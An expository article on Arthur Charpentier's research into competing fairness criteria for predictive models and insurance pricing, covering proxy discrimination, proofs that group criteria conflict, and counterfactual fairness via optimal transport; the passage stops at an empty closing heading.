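# Arthur Charpentier on competing fairness criteria in predictive models and insurance pricing

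## Insurance pricing, discrimination and Charpentier's starting point

Fairness criteria are mathematical conditions on a predictive model, each defining one way its predictions should treat people alike across groups such as men and women, or people of different ethnic origins. Researchers have proposed a dozen or more, and a model that satisfies one of the best-known criteria will usually violate another. All of them are hard to apply to insurance, because an insurer sets prices by predicting what each customer will cost, and the law or common morality restricts unequal treatment based on several of the characteristics that help it predict.

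Arthur Charpentier, a professor of mathematics at the Université du Québec à Montréal, has worked on this problem as an actuary. He studied actuarial science and mathematical economics in Paris, received his doctorate from KU Leuven in 2006, and is a fellow of the French Institute of Actuaries, where he used to direct the data science programme. His main work on the subject is the book *Insurance, Biases, Discrimination and Fairness* (2024), whose nearly 500 pages cover insurance models, their data, fairness criteria and ways to correct models that fail those criteria. He also leads a research project on fairness in insurance markets, supported by the foundation of the reinsurer SCOR from 2023 to 2026. The project's page, the SCOR Foundation's *Fairness of predictive models*, lists dozens of publications and talks, many with doctoral students and colleagues.

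### From data to a premium

An insurer must set its price before it knows its costs, because the customer pays a fixed premium now for cover against a loss whose date and size are unknown. Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023), in *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters*, call this an inverted production cycle, and it is why insurers depend on prediction.

Write Y for the outcome, here a policyholder's total loss over the year, and X for the covariates, the facts about driver, car and address that the insurer may use. S is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin on which the law or morality restricts unequal treatment. The pure premium, meaning the price before expenses and profit, is the average loss among people who share the same covariates:

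μ(x) = E[Y | X = x]

Nobody knows μ exactly, so the actuary estimates it with a model m, using past policies and their claims. The actuary wants E[m(X)] = E[Y], so that premiums match losses over the whole portfolio. Charpentier and his co-authors call this the balance property. It doesn't determine how much each policyholder pays. One flat price for everybody can satisfy it, and so can a tariff that charges men more than women.

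Much of the fairness literature starts from a simpler outcome, where Y is 1 if some event occurs (a loan default, a death within the year, a claim) and 0 if it does not. The score m(x), between 0 and 1, estimates the event's probability. To make a decision, the analyst picks a threshold τ and predicts Ŷ = 1 for everyone whose score exceeds it. A bank needs a threshold to grant or refuse a loan, but a motor insurer setting a price needs the score itself or, better, the expected cost. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, studied a Québec portfolio of some 768,000 vehicles in which about 97% of the records contain no claim. A model that predicted "no claim" every time would be right for about 97% of the records but useless for pricing. When a policy pays a fixed sum if the event happens, as most life insurance does,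 the pure premium is that sum multiplied by the score. In motor insurance the size of the loss also varies, and a fairness criterion for yes-or-no predictions must be rewritten before it can be applied to a price.

The base rate of a group is the share of its members for whom the event actually occurs, P(Y=1 | S=s). In the motor insurance data that Charpentier and colleagues use, the chance of a claim within the year is 8.94% for men and 8.20% for women, against 8.67% overall. If every claim cost $1,000, the average man would cost his insurer $89.40 and the average woman $82.00.

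### Actuarial fairness and solidarity

Whether men should pay the extra $7.40 depends on what one thinks insurance is for. Under actuarial fairness, each premium should equal the expected cost of the risk insured, so men should pay more. Côté and colleagues trace the idea to economic theory, particularly Kenneth Arrow's 1963 work, and note that the Casualty Actuarial Society, a North American professional body, wrote it into its ratemaking principles in 1988.

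Competition pushes insurers the same way. If one company charges everybody $86.70 and a rival offers women $82.00, the women leave, and the first company goes on collecting $86.70 from men who cost it $89.40. In *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning*, Grari, Charpentier and Detyniecki (2022) describe this mechanism, known as adverse selection, as the reason insurers group customers by risk and try to avoid cross-subsidies between the groups. A legal ban that binds every insurer would also bind the rival, which weakens adverse selection as an argument against such a ban. But it explains why few companies would give up a predictive variable alone.

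Solidarity is the principle that policyholders should share some differences in risk, so that those who carry them do not pay for them alone. Every insurance contract involves some sharing, because the lucky pay for the unlucky. The dispute is about differences that the insurer can foresee. Barry and Charpentier (2022), in *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance*, set out the division with a standard identity. Let Θ stand for everything there is to know about a person's risk. Then

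Var[Y] = E[Var(Y | Θ)] + Var(E[Y | Θ])

The term E[Var(Y | Θ)] is the random variation that remains once Θ is known. The insurer bears it, and pooling averages it out. The term Var(E[Y | Θ]) is the spread in expected cost between high-risk and low-risk people. If premiums follow Θ, policyholders bear that spread themselves, while under a flat premium the pool bears it too. No insurer observes Θ, but each useful new covariate lets the insurer shift a little more of the total variance onto policyholders. Côté and colleagues describe the limiting case, an "oracle" insurer that foresees every claim and charges each customer exactly his own future loss, which leaves no risk to transfer.

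Charpentier distrusts the word "fairness" in "actuarial fairness". "Actuaries are paid to discriminate," he told Baker (2024) in *Actuarial Ethics and the Future of the Profession*, an interview in *The European Actuary*. He added that economists had coined the term to describe efficiency and accuracy, not ethics. A higher premium seems legitimate to him for someone who takes up extreme sports, because that person chose the risk, but he finds it very hard to say whether a surcharge is fair or unfair for someone with a hearing disability, who did not. Chosen and unchosen risks are difficult to separate in practice. Barry and Charpentier point out that living on a flood plain can look like a choice even when people can't afford to live elsewhere.

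Other researchers describe the same opposition. Chalkias, Jarzabkowski, Kavas and colleagues (2025), in *That's not fair! Navigating the duality of fairness in insurance*, find it in disaster insurance, where extreme weather raises losses, and therefore risk-based premiums, in the most exposed areas. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (2026) expresses it as a parameter, α. Premiums differ fully by sensitive attribute at α = 0, and the attribute makes no difference within a risk class at α = 1. An insurer or regulator can choose any value in between, which makes the compromise explicit but doesn't settle which value to use.

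### Statistical discrimination and the individual

Economists have a defence of charging by group. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (Charpentier, 2022), a preprint survey of the field, traces it to Edmund Phelps in 1972 and to Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain in 1977. An employer, a police officer or an insurer cannot see the trait that matters, such as productivity or careful driving. Group membership is visible and correlates with the trait, so a decision-maker who wants to make as few mistakes as possible will use it. This is called statistical discrimination. It needs no hostility towards the group, so some economists call it "efficient" discrimination.

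Gary Becker, another economist in this tradition, proposed a way to distinguish statistical discrimination from prejudice. If airport guards search one group more than others, they can record how many searches in each group turn up a weapon, and use the records to check whether the extra searches were an efficient use of their time. Charpentier remarks that actuaries have more or less this standard in mind when they speak of a fair classification. Becker conceded that profiling is unfair to the innocent members of the group. The insurance counterpart is the careful male driver, who pays $89.40 because of what other men do and would still be charged for their driving if the average for men were more accurate.

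The law tends to side with that driver. Charpentier observes that the right to equal treatment belongs to individuals. A man or a woman can invoke it against an employer, but women as a group cannot. Insurers reason from averages and aim for a kind of equality within the group. The two views conflicted in the American *Norris* case of 1983, which concerned retirement plans that paid women less per month because women live longer. Barry and Charpentier quote the ruling: "even a true generalization about class cannot justify class-based treatment." Taken literally, that sentence would outlaw every tariff class and most of the insurance business. Lawmakers instead restrict particular characteristics and leave the rest to actuaries. In the European Union, a 2004 directive and a 2011 court ruling ended the use of sex in insurance pricing from 21 December 2012, but insurers still commonly use age.

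### Leaving the sensitive attribute out

The obvious way to obey such a ban is to delete S from the data. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness, meaning that S enters neither the score nor the choice of threshold, and the modeller does nothing else. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) likens the EU rule to this approach. Under the rule, the premium π must satisfy π(x, man) = π(x, woman) for every risk profile x. EU law only partly restricts proxies for sex, so a genuine risk factor that correlates with sex may stay in the tariff.

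Barry and Charpentier sort the historical complaints about insurance classes into three kinds. Some classes rested on plain prejudice. Others rested on a correlation that was not causal, as when plaintiffs in the 1980s argued that men's higher motor claims came from their higher mileage. A third kind captured a real cause of risk that society preferred to share, as with genetic data in health insurance. Where critics won, regulators usually prohibited the variable, and for a long time this seemed to be enough. In *Melting contestation*, a short summary of a later version of the work, Barry and Charpentier (2023) judge that prohibition was very effective in traditional models, where an actuary chose the variables by hand. Insurers can now draw on sensors, purchases and online behaviour, and algorithms can select the variables themselves. As a result, discrimination through a proxy variable,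 which used to require intent, can now happen without anyone noticing. In 2022, however, Barry and Charpentier reported that actual pricing models had changed little, and they presented their argument as one about what the new techniques make possible.

Charpentier's preprint calls unawareness "a very bad idea", for two reasons. The first is that other variables stand in for the missing one. A little algebra shows how. Let μ(x, s) be the expected loss of people with covariates x in group s. A model that never sees S, but predicts as well as it can from X, arrives at

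E[Y | X = x] = μ(x, 0) · P(S=0 | X=x) + μ(x, 1) · P(S=1 | X=x)

The weights are the probabilities that a person with these covariates belongs to each group. In effect the model guesses S from X and prices the guess. One can avoid this by giving everybody the same weights, P(S=0) and P(S=1), whatever their covariates. Côté and colleagues call the resulting price the "aware" premium, since the actuary needs S to compute it, and they call the price from the formula above the "unaware" premium. The gap between them is

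[P(S=1 | X=x) − P(S=1)] × [μ(x, 1) − μ(x, 0)]

The difference between the unaware and aware premiums vanishes if the covariates carry no information about the sensitive attribute S, or if S makes no difference to risk once the covariates are known. Otherwise, part of a permitted variable's influence on the price comes from its association with S, which is called a proxy effect. Suppose a hypothetical driver's expected loss would be $600 in group 1 and $450 in group 0, and group 1 makes up 40% of customers. If the driver's covariates suggest an 80% chance of belonging to group 1, the unaware premium uses that 80% as the weight on group 1 and comes to $570. The aware premium uses the 40% share instead and comes to $510. The driver therefore pays $60 more under the unaware premium for having covariates typical of group 1, even if the driver is actually in group 0.

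The Québec study measures these gaps on real policies from 2016 and 2017. Its sensitive attribute is a low credit score, which about 40% of the sample has and which correlates with income, race and gender. The authors removed the score and had a machine-learning model price at-fault damage from 16 other variables. Driving experience and the presence of a property insurance policy were among the main proxies for the score, the latter presumably because it indicates home ownership. Most drivers paid slightly less, with rebates of at most $23 across the segments the authors identified. A minority paid more to offset this, with overpricing of 15% to 30% for the worst affected. The effect was largest in the segment of inexperienced drivers without property insurance, where the median overcharge was $70 on average losses of $540. The main proxies were ordinary variables, and motor insurers have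 long asked about driving experience. This casts doubt on the claim that deleting the sensitive attribute worked well in traditional models, and suggests that nobody was measuring the gaps that remained.

Deleting the credit score still narrowed the gap between the two credit groups' premiums. The authors measure this gap with a distance that is zero when the two premium distributions coincide. The distance was about 117 with the credit score in the model, about 63 without it, and about 50 with the aware premium. Barry and Charpentier quote a claim from Charpentier's earlier work that removing the variable is likely to amplify discrimination. These figures do not support that claim if the comparison is with a model that uses the score openly, but they do show a wider gap than under a model that controls for the score. The analysis assumes that no hidden common cause distorts the estimates.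 The authors also altered the insurer's prices for confidentiality, so the results cannot be used to judge that company.

Charpentier's second reason is that without S nobody can measure the discrimination or correct it. Côté and colleagues could calculate the overcharge in dollars only because their partner insurer had recorded credit scores. To equalize men's and women's average premiums in the motor data, Charpentier and colleagues first consider the simplest remedy, raising every woman's premium by 5.8% and lowering every man's by 3%. In the $1,000 example, both averages then come to $86.70. The insurer has to know each customer's sex to do this, and will generally charge a man and a woman with identical covariates different prices, which the European rule forbids. If it ignores sex instead, Barry and Charpentier point out, other variables will capture the difference in risk and the two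 averages will still differ.

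## Group criteria and the proofs that they conflict

A group criterion compares whole groups and does not constrain how any particular pair of people is treated. Equal average premiums for men and women are one example. Charpentier's preprint has a table of thirteen such criteria. Most belong to one of three families, each defined by a statement of independence involving the sensitive attribute S, the true outcome Y and the prediction. The notation A ⊥ B means that knowing A gives no information about B, and A ⊥ B | C means that this holds among cases with the same C.

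### Three families of criteria

Demographic parity requires

Ŷ ⊥ S

For yes-or-no predictions, parity requires that the same share of each group receive a positive prediction. For premiums, weak parity requires only equal group averages, while strong parity requires equal distributions, so that the same share of each group pays less than $300, less than $400, and so on. If every woman pays $500 while half the men pay $200 and half pay $800, the premiums satisfy weak parity but not strong parity.

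Parity does not take actual outcomes into account. Charpentier gives the example of an event that happens to 25% of one group and 75% of the other. A model that predicted every case correctly would make positive predictions for 25% of the first group and 75% of the second, and so would violate parity. *Measuring and Mitigating Biases in Motor Insurance Pricing* (Moriah, Vermet and Charpentier, 2023) gives the main reason for wanting parity anyway, which is that the recorded outcomes may reflect past unfair treatment, and a model that fits them well will repeat it.

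Equalized odds allows for differences in outcome. It requires

Ŷ ⊥ S | Y

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the event for whom the model predicted it, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the event for whom the model predicted it. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same in each group. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only equal true positive rates. Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed both criteria in 2016. A perfect predictor satisfies equalized odds because its TPR is 100% and its FPR is zero in each group. But the criterion treats the observed outcomes Y as correct, and Moriah and colleagues warn that any unfairness in Y will pass into the predictions.

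Calibration starts from people who received the same score and asks what happened to them afterwards. The independence statement is

Y ⊥ S | m(X)

On its own, this would let a score of 30% mean a 20% chance of the event, provided that it meant 20% in both groups. Calibration within groups also requires the score to be correct:

P(Y=1 | m(X)=μ, S=s) = μ

Predictive parity, Y ⊥ S | Ŷ, is the counterpart for yes-or-no predictions. Positive and negative predictions must each be right equally often in every group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova's version covers only positive predictions.

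The literature also calls the three independence statements independence, separation and sufficiency. In a discussion paper, the French insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), treats them as three distinct normative conceptions, where independence means parity of outcomes and separation means parity of error rates.

Moriah and colleagues restate all three for premiums. With π for the premium, their weak forms are:

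- demographic parity: E[π | S=s] = E[π]
- equalized odds: E[π | S=s, Y] = E[π | Y]
- predictive parity: E[Y | S=s, π] = E[Y | π]

The strong forms replace each average with the whole distribution. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* explains that, under the weak form of predictive parity, customers who pay the same premium get the same amount back in claims, on average, whichever group they belong to.

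The preprint contains two slips in these definitions. It swaps two names, defining "equalized odds" as equal true positive rates alone and equality of opportunity as equal true and false positive rates, although its summary table follows the usual convention. It also prints the independence condition for calibration as Y ⊥ m(X) | S, which would mean that the score carries no information about the outcome within a group. The preceding sentence describes the condition correctly, and Moriah and colleagues print the correct form.

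### Twenty-four people and one threshold

Charpentier adapts a small example from the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth. A model scores 24 people, 8 in one group and 16 in the other, and predicts the event for everyone who scores above a single threshold. The preprint reports the results as percentages, from which the counts can be calculated.

| | Group of 8 | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
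| People with the event (base rate) | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Positive predictions | 2 of 8 (25%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| True positive rate | 2 of 5 (40%) | 8 of 9 (88.9%) |
| False positive rate | 0 of 3 (0%) | 4 of 7 (57.1%) |
| Positive predictions that are right | 2 of 2 (100%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |

The model fails demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. The preprint presents the group of 8 as the lower-risk group because its scores are lower, but the event happens to its members slightly more often. The score therefore ranks the two groups in the wrong order, and a better score could narrow several of the gaps between the groups at the same time. The example shows how to compute the criteria without showing that they conflict.

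The threshold in the table is the "fairer" of two whose accuracy Charpentier compares, because it brings the groups' rates of positive prediction as close together as one common threshold can. It makes 8 errors in 24. The threshold with the fewest errors makes 7, but it predicts the event for nobody in the group of 8, so it misses all five cases there. One extra error in 24 is a small loss of accuracy, but the data set is invented and can't show how much a real insurer would lose by imposing parity.

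Even the fairer threshold leaves one group's rate at a third of the other's. Under the American "four-fifths rule", which California introduced for employee selection in 1972 and federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% counts as evidence of disparate impact. A lower threshold for the group of 8 and a higher one for the group of 16 would give both a rate of 50%, but applying them requires knowing each person's group.

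Equalized odds is harder to reach. Each group has an ROC curve, which plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold varies. The two curves in the example do not cross, so fixed thresholds cannot achieve equalized odds. Charpentier concludes that equalized odds is impossible, but the preprint explains earlier that the threshold can also be drawn at random, which reaches points below the curve. The modeller can therefore worsen the predictions for one group until its error rates match the other's.

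### Where the criteria exclude each other

A better model would not remove the conflicts below. In the proofs, Y, Ŷ and S each take two values, and the two groups have base rates p₀ and p₁, neither of which is 0 or 1.

Suppose that a prediction satisfies equalized odds, so that both groups share one TPR and one FPR. The positive predictions in group s come partly from people with the event and partly from people without it:

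P(Ŷ=1 | S=s) = TPR · p_s + FPR · (1 − p_s)

Demographic parity makes the left-hand side the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

(TPR − FPR)(p₀ − p₁) = 0

Either the base rates are equal or TPR = FPR. If TPR = FPR, people with the event are no more likely to receive a positive prediction than people without it, so the prediction is useless.

This proof depends on Y having only two values, which matters for insurance. Suppose each policyholder loses nothing, $1,000 or $5,000. In group A, a third of policyholders have each of these outcomes. In group B, half lose nothing and half lose $5,000. The insurer charges either a low or a high premium, and in both groups the high premium falls on 20% of those who lose nothing, 50% of those who lose $1,000 and 80% of those who lose $5,000. Equalized odds therefore holds by construction. Parity also holds, because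 half of each group pays the high premium. Yet the premium is informative, and the groups' expected losses differ, at $2,000 for A and $2,500 for B.

Parity and calibration conflict whatever values Y takes. If a score is calibrated within groups, averaging it over a group gives

E[m(X) | S=s] = E[Y | S=s] = p_s

Even weak parity makes the left-hand side equal across groups, so p₀ = p₁. For a premium, the group's expected loss replaces p_s. In the motor data with claims of $1,000, calibrated premiums must average $89.40 for men and $82.00 for women, however the insurer uses its other variables. A tariff with equal averages must therefore misprice at least one sex.

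*Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration* cites a related result from Charpentier's 2024 book. If a premium satisfies both independence and sufficiency, Y and S must be independent, even if the premium does not equal the expected loss. Under independence, both groups have the same distribution of premiums. Under sufficiency, they have the same distribution of losses at each premium, so their losses have the same distribution overall.

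The best-known conflict, between equalized odds and predictive parity, came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. The tool's makers replied that it was calibrated. As *Maximal combinations of fairness definitions* recounts, defendants with the same score had similar rearrest rates in both groups. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016, and Chouldechova in 2017, proved that no imperfect tool could have met both criteria while the base rates differed. Charpentier's preprint cites both papers for their definitions but states the conflict without attributing it, while Moriah and colleagues cite both for the conflict.

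For yes-or-no predictions, let PPV_s be the share of positive predictions in group s that are right. Under equalized odds, Bayes' rule gives

PPV_s / (1 − PPV_s) = (TPR / FPR) · p_s / (1 − p_s)

If TPR and FPR are both above zero, equal values of PPV force equal base rates. With unequal base rates, one of the two must be zero. Among people with a negative prediction, the odds of having the event are

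(1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR) · p_s / (1 − p_s)

and by the same reasoning these can match only if TPR or FPR equals one. Two predictors meet both demands. One is always right (TPR = 1, FPR = 0) and the other is always wrong (TPR = 0, FPR = 1). A model that gives everybody the same prediction does not escape either, because it is right at a different rate in each group.

Chouldechova's narrower version of predictive parity is compatible with equalized odds in more cases. A model with a false positive rate of zero makes only correct positive predictions, so it satisfies this version. If it also misses the same share of events in each group, it satisfies equalized odds too.

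Kleinberg and colleagues worked with scores. Let b₁ be the average score of people with the event and b₀ that of people without it, and require both averages to be the same in each group. Since a calibrated score averages p_s in group s,

p_s = b₁ · p_s + b₀ · (1 − p_s), and so p_s / (1 − p_s) = b₀ / (1 − b₁)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the base rates must be equal unless b₁ = 1, which forces b₀ = 0 and means perfect prediction. This result applies when both conditions are imposed on the same score. A calibrated score can still produce yes-or-no decisions with equal error rates, for example by using a different threshold for each group, and *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) stresses that these two properties are compatible. However, those decisions will fail predictive parity.

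For premiums and losses with many possible values, the strong forms of equalized odds and predictive parity conflict if every combination of loss and premium can occur. Under equalized odds, once you know someone's loss, the premium gives no further information about their group. Under predictive parity, once you know the premium, the loss gives no further information about their group. If both hold, the probability of belonging to group 1 depends on the loss alone and also on the premium alone. This is possible only if the probability is constant, so the group S and the loss Y are independent. For classifiers, Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, start from the known conflict between the exact criteria and study relaxed versions of both.

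### A prediction that passes by being useless

Charpentier's preprint tests these results in a worked comparison of two groups with base rates of 60% and 40%, where every true and false positive rate is 50%. Equalized odds holds because these rates are the same in both groups, and demographic parity holds because half of each group receives a positive prediction. The base rates differ by 20 percentage points, so the product in the first proof is zero only because TPR − FPR is zero. This also means the predictions are no better than a coin toss. Positive predictions are correct 60% of the time in one group and 40% in the other, matching the base rates, so predictive parity fails.

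The same numbers expose an error in the preprint's own argument. Its formula for the share of correct positive predictions is

PPV_s = TPR · P(S=s) / [TPR · P(S=s) + FPR · (1 − P(S=s))]

where P(S=s) is the group's share of the population. The base rate P(Y=1 | S=s) belongs there instead. The preprint accordingly says that the conflict arises when the groups differ in size. In the worked comparison each group's counts add up to 100, so the printed formula gives 50% for both groups, while the counts themselves give 60% and 40%. With the base rate in its place, the formula gives the right answers. Group size is irrelevant, and an insurer with equal numbers of men and women faces the conflict all the same.

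All these proofs concern exact equality, which Charpentier notes no real data set will show. If some difference is tolerated, how much the conflict matters depends on the gap between base rates. In the motor data, men's and women's chances of a claim differ by 0.74 percentage points. By the first proof, if a yes-or-no prediction has equalized odds, its positive prediction rates for men and women would differ by at most 0.74 points. Even for a perfect predictor, the ratio of these rates would be 8.20 to 8.94, or about 0.92, which passes the four-fifths rule. Calibrated average premiums have the same ratio. With base rates of 25% and 75%, a perfect predictor's ratio would be one third, which fails the rule.

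### Claims that have not happened yet

Equalized odds compares people who had the same claims. The difficulty in insurance is that claims depend so much on luck. More than 90% of the men and of the women in the motor data make no claim in a year, including many bad drivers. Equalized odds therefore compares what men and women pay within a class that includes both reckless and careful drivers. The insurer also doesn't know the claims when it sets the price, but this alone is a weak objection, because a bank doesn't know who will default either, and both can check their predictions later.

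Baumann and Loi (2023), in *Fairness and Risk*, reject both independence and separation for insurance premiums and propose sufficiency. An insurer could check separation on last year's policies, but actual losses are a poor measure of the risk each customer posed. Checking sufficiency also requires past claims, but it groups customers by premium, which the insurer knows at sale.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, constructed a counterexample to all three families of criteria. Two permitted variables, X₁ and X₂, and a protected one, D, follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. The loss Y has mean X₁ and variance 1 + X₂². D has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with X₂, but it has no bearing on the loss once X₁ and X₂ are known. The best price is therefore X₁, whether or not the insurer knows D, and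 no proxy effect can arise. Losses and prices can be negative, and Lindholm and colleagues acknowledge that the model is unrealistic.

This price fails demographic parity because X₁ is correlated with D. It also fails equalized odds, under which knowing D would not change the distribution of prices among policyholders whose loss is zero. In a simulation with 10 million draws, the variance of the price was 0.604 among all such policyholders and 0.520 among those who also had D = 0. The price fails strong predictive parity too, because D gives some information about X₂ and therefore about how widely losses vary around the price.

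The example counts less against predictive parity than against the other two criteria. At any given price, the expected loss equals that price whatever the value of D, so the weak form that Moriah and colleagues define for premiums holds. Lindholm and colleagues suggest looking for weaker forms of the criteria. Weaker forms of demographic parity and equalized odds still fail here, because average prices vary with D, both overall and among people with the same loss.

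They also object that whether parity allows a price depends on the insurer's mix of customers. If D and X₁ are uncorrelated in a second insurer's portfolio, that insurer may price on X₁ under parity while the first may not, although X₁ predicts losses equally well for both. European Commission guidelines would allow both to use it. A defender of solidarity can answer that parity was never meant to detect proxy effects, and that a difference between groups' average premiums is objectionable even when it entirely reflects real risk. This defence does not work for equalized odds, which allows groups' average premiums to differ but still rules out a price that is free of proxy effects.

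## Individual and counterfactual fairness

Group criteria compare only whole groups, so premiums can satisfy them even when two drivers with almost the same record pay very different prices. Tests of individual fairness can reveal such cases by comparing a person with similar people. Tests of counterfactual fairness compare a person with who they would have been if their sensitive attribute had been different.

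### Treating similar people similarly

The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues gave the standard definition of individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011). They assume a function d(x, x′) that measures how much two people x and x′ differ for the purpose at hand. A model M gives each person a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 70% chance of a loan, and D measures the distance between two such distributions. For every pair of people, the model must satisfy

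D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

A premium is a single number, so the condition becomes |π(x) − π(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′). If the distance d between two drivers is $20, their premiums may differ by at most $20. A flat premium always satisfies this condition, so Dwork and colleagues look for the most accurate model that satisfies it.

Someone has to choose d, and it is unclear how. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, calls this the major shortcoming of the original definition and thinks it has arguably held back practical use of the criterion. Dwork and colleagues acknowledged the shortcoming themselves. Some researchers have tried to learn d from data by sorting people into clusters, while others have asked a panel of ethics experts to compare pairs of candidates. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no sample of comparisons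 can guarantee the condition for every pair in the population.

In insurance, the choice of d largely determines whether a tariff counts as fair. If d is the difference between two people's expected costs, a premium equal to expected cost satisfies the inequality, even if a man and a woman with the same car, record and address pay different amounts. If d is instead zero for any two people who differ only in S, that difference in premiums violates it. The inequality gives no reason to prefer either choice.

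### Changing the attribute and what follows from it

Counterfactual fairness replaces the measure of similarity with a causal model. Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). In the notation used so far, a prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{S←s} = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s′} = y | X = x, S = s)

The subscript S←s′ means that S takes the value s′ in an imagined world. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) restates the condition and requires it to hold for every y and every value s′ that the attribute can take. Both sides condition on the same observed person, with covariates x and actual attribute s. The analyst infers the person's unobserved traits U from x and s, sets S to s′, and recalculates the covariates and the prediction with U unchanged.

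Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with motor insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but for reasons unrelated to their driving. An insurer that prices on car colour alone will overcharge members of that race, even though its tariff does not include race. Suppose a score X for liking red equals aggressiveness U plus S, with S = 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else. A driver with X = 3 then has U = 2 if S = 1 and U = 3 if S = 0. In a linear model, regressing on both X and S recovers U, so the predictions are counterfactually fair. The insurer has to use race to achieve this, and two drivers with the same taste in cars pay different prices if only one of them belongs to that race.

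*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) describes counterfactual fairness as still underexplored in insurance. The phrase "had this person's S been different" can mean two things. The *ceteris paribus* ("other things equal") version changes S and holds the covariates fixed. Every premium that does not take S as an input passes this test automatically, including the unaware premium, despite its proxy effects. The *mutatis mutandis* version also changes whatever S influences, as Kusner and colleagues do with the colour of the car.

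Charpentier, Flachaire and Gallic (2023), in *Optimal Transport for Counterfactual Estimation*, apply the distinction to about 3.4 million American births in 2013, roughly a third of which were "non-natural" deliveries, usually caesareans. They ask how likely such a delivery would have been if the mother had been Black. Babies of Black mothers weigh less on average, and weight affects the delivery. Let m₀(x) and m₁(x) be the predicted probabilities of a non-natural delivery for non-Black and Black mothers whose baby weighs x. The *ceteris paribus* difference, m₁(x) − m₀(x), keeps the weight fixed. The *mutatis mutandis* difference, m₁(x*) − m₀(x), changes it to x*, the weight the baby would have had if the mother had been Black.

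### Matching people by rank

Nobody observes x*, so Charpentier, Flachaire and Gallic estimate it with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. With one covariate the solution is simple. If F₀ and F₁ are the distribution functions of the covariate in the two groups, then

x* = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x))

A baby at the 30th percentile of weight among non-Black mothers' babies is matched to the 30th percentile among Black mothers' babies. For birth weight, this means subtracting a nearly constant amount. The mother's weight gain during pregnancy is more spread out in one group than in the other, so the adjustment raises some values and lowers others.

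The more familiar matching method pairs each person with the closest unmatched person in the other group. Charpentier and colleagues object that its results depend on the order in which the analyst picks people, because those picked last get whoever remains. Optimal transport forms all the pairs together. With several covariates, however, there is no single ranking to match people by, and when the groups differ in size, optimal transport generally matches each person to a weighted mix of people.

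Matching by rank also assumes that a person would keep their rank if their group S changed. This holds if the covariate is X = h(S, U), where h increases with a single hidden trait U. It may not hold otherwise, and data on the two groups cannot settle the question because each person belongs to only one. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) proves that optimal transport recovers causal effects only under specific assumptions. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) defends transport on the grounds that it changes a person's characteristics as little as possible while giving them values that occur in the other group.

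### Following a causal graph

Ordinary transport moves all the covariates at once, without accounting for how they influence each other. In *Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2024) move them one at a time, in the order given by a causal graph. Suppose S influences x₁ and x₂, and x₁ also influences x₂. The method first replaces a person's x₁ with x₁*, the value at the same rank in the other group. It then finds the person's rank on x₂ among members of their own group with the same x₁, and takes the x₂ value at that rank among members of the other group who have x₁*.

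The analyst must supply the graph, and S must have no causes in it. The basic method needs continuous covariates, though the paper adds a procedure for categorical ones. The estimates also become less reliable the more direct causes a variable has, because fewer people share the same values on all of them.

In a simulated example, one member of group 0 has a score of 18.2%. The score of this person's counterpart in group 1 is 61.4% if x₁ influences x₂ and 56.3% if x₂ influences x₁. Under the first graph the increase of about 43 percentage points breaks down as follows:

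- changing S alone: −10.66 points
- then changing x₁: +15.63 points
- then changing x₂: +38.18 points

An auditor who changed only S would conclude that membership of group 1 lowers the score, while the full comparison shows a large increase. The breakdown also helps separate legitimate effects from discrimination, which the total cannot do. Fernandes Machado and colleagues note that hospitals are not discriminating if Black mothers have fewer operations because their babies are smaller. They use this case to argue for changing birth weight along with race, but the resulting total includes the effect that passes through weight, so anyone who considers that effect legitimate has to subtract it.

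They also test the method on American law school data, using undergraduate grades and an admission test to predict whether a student's first-year grade will be above the median. On average, Black students' predicted probability would rise by 37 percentage points in the counterfactual world if the model uses race, and by 18 points, about half as much, if it does not. Two other methods, one of which ignores the causal graph, give nearly the same averages.

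That agreement is weaker support than it seems. By construction, the counterparts of all Black students together have the same distribution of characteristics as the white students. Their average prediction is therefore the white students' average prediction, and the measure reduces to

E[m | S=1] − E[m | S=0]

This is the gap that weak demographic parity requires to be zero. Any method that exactly reproduces the white students' distribution gives the same number, whatever graph it uses. The graph does affect the results for individuals, as the simulated example shows.

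If every member of group 0 gets the same prediction as their counterpart, and the counterparts together have the same distribution as group 1, then the two groups have the same distribution of predictions. This kind of counterfactual fairness therefore implies strong demographic parity, and it conflicts with calibration whenever the groups' expected losses differ.

### Urban and rural drivers

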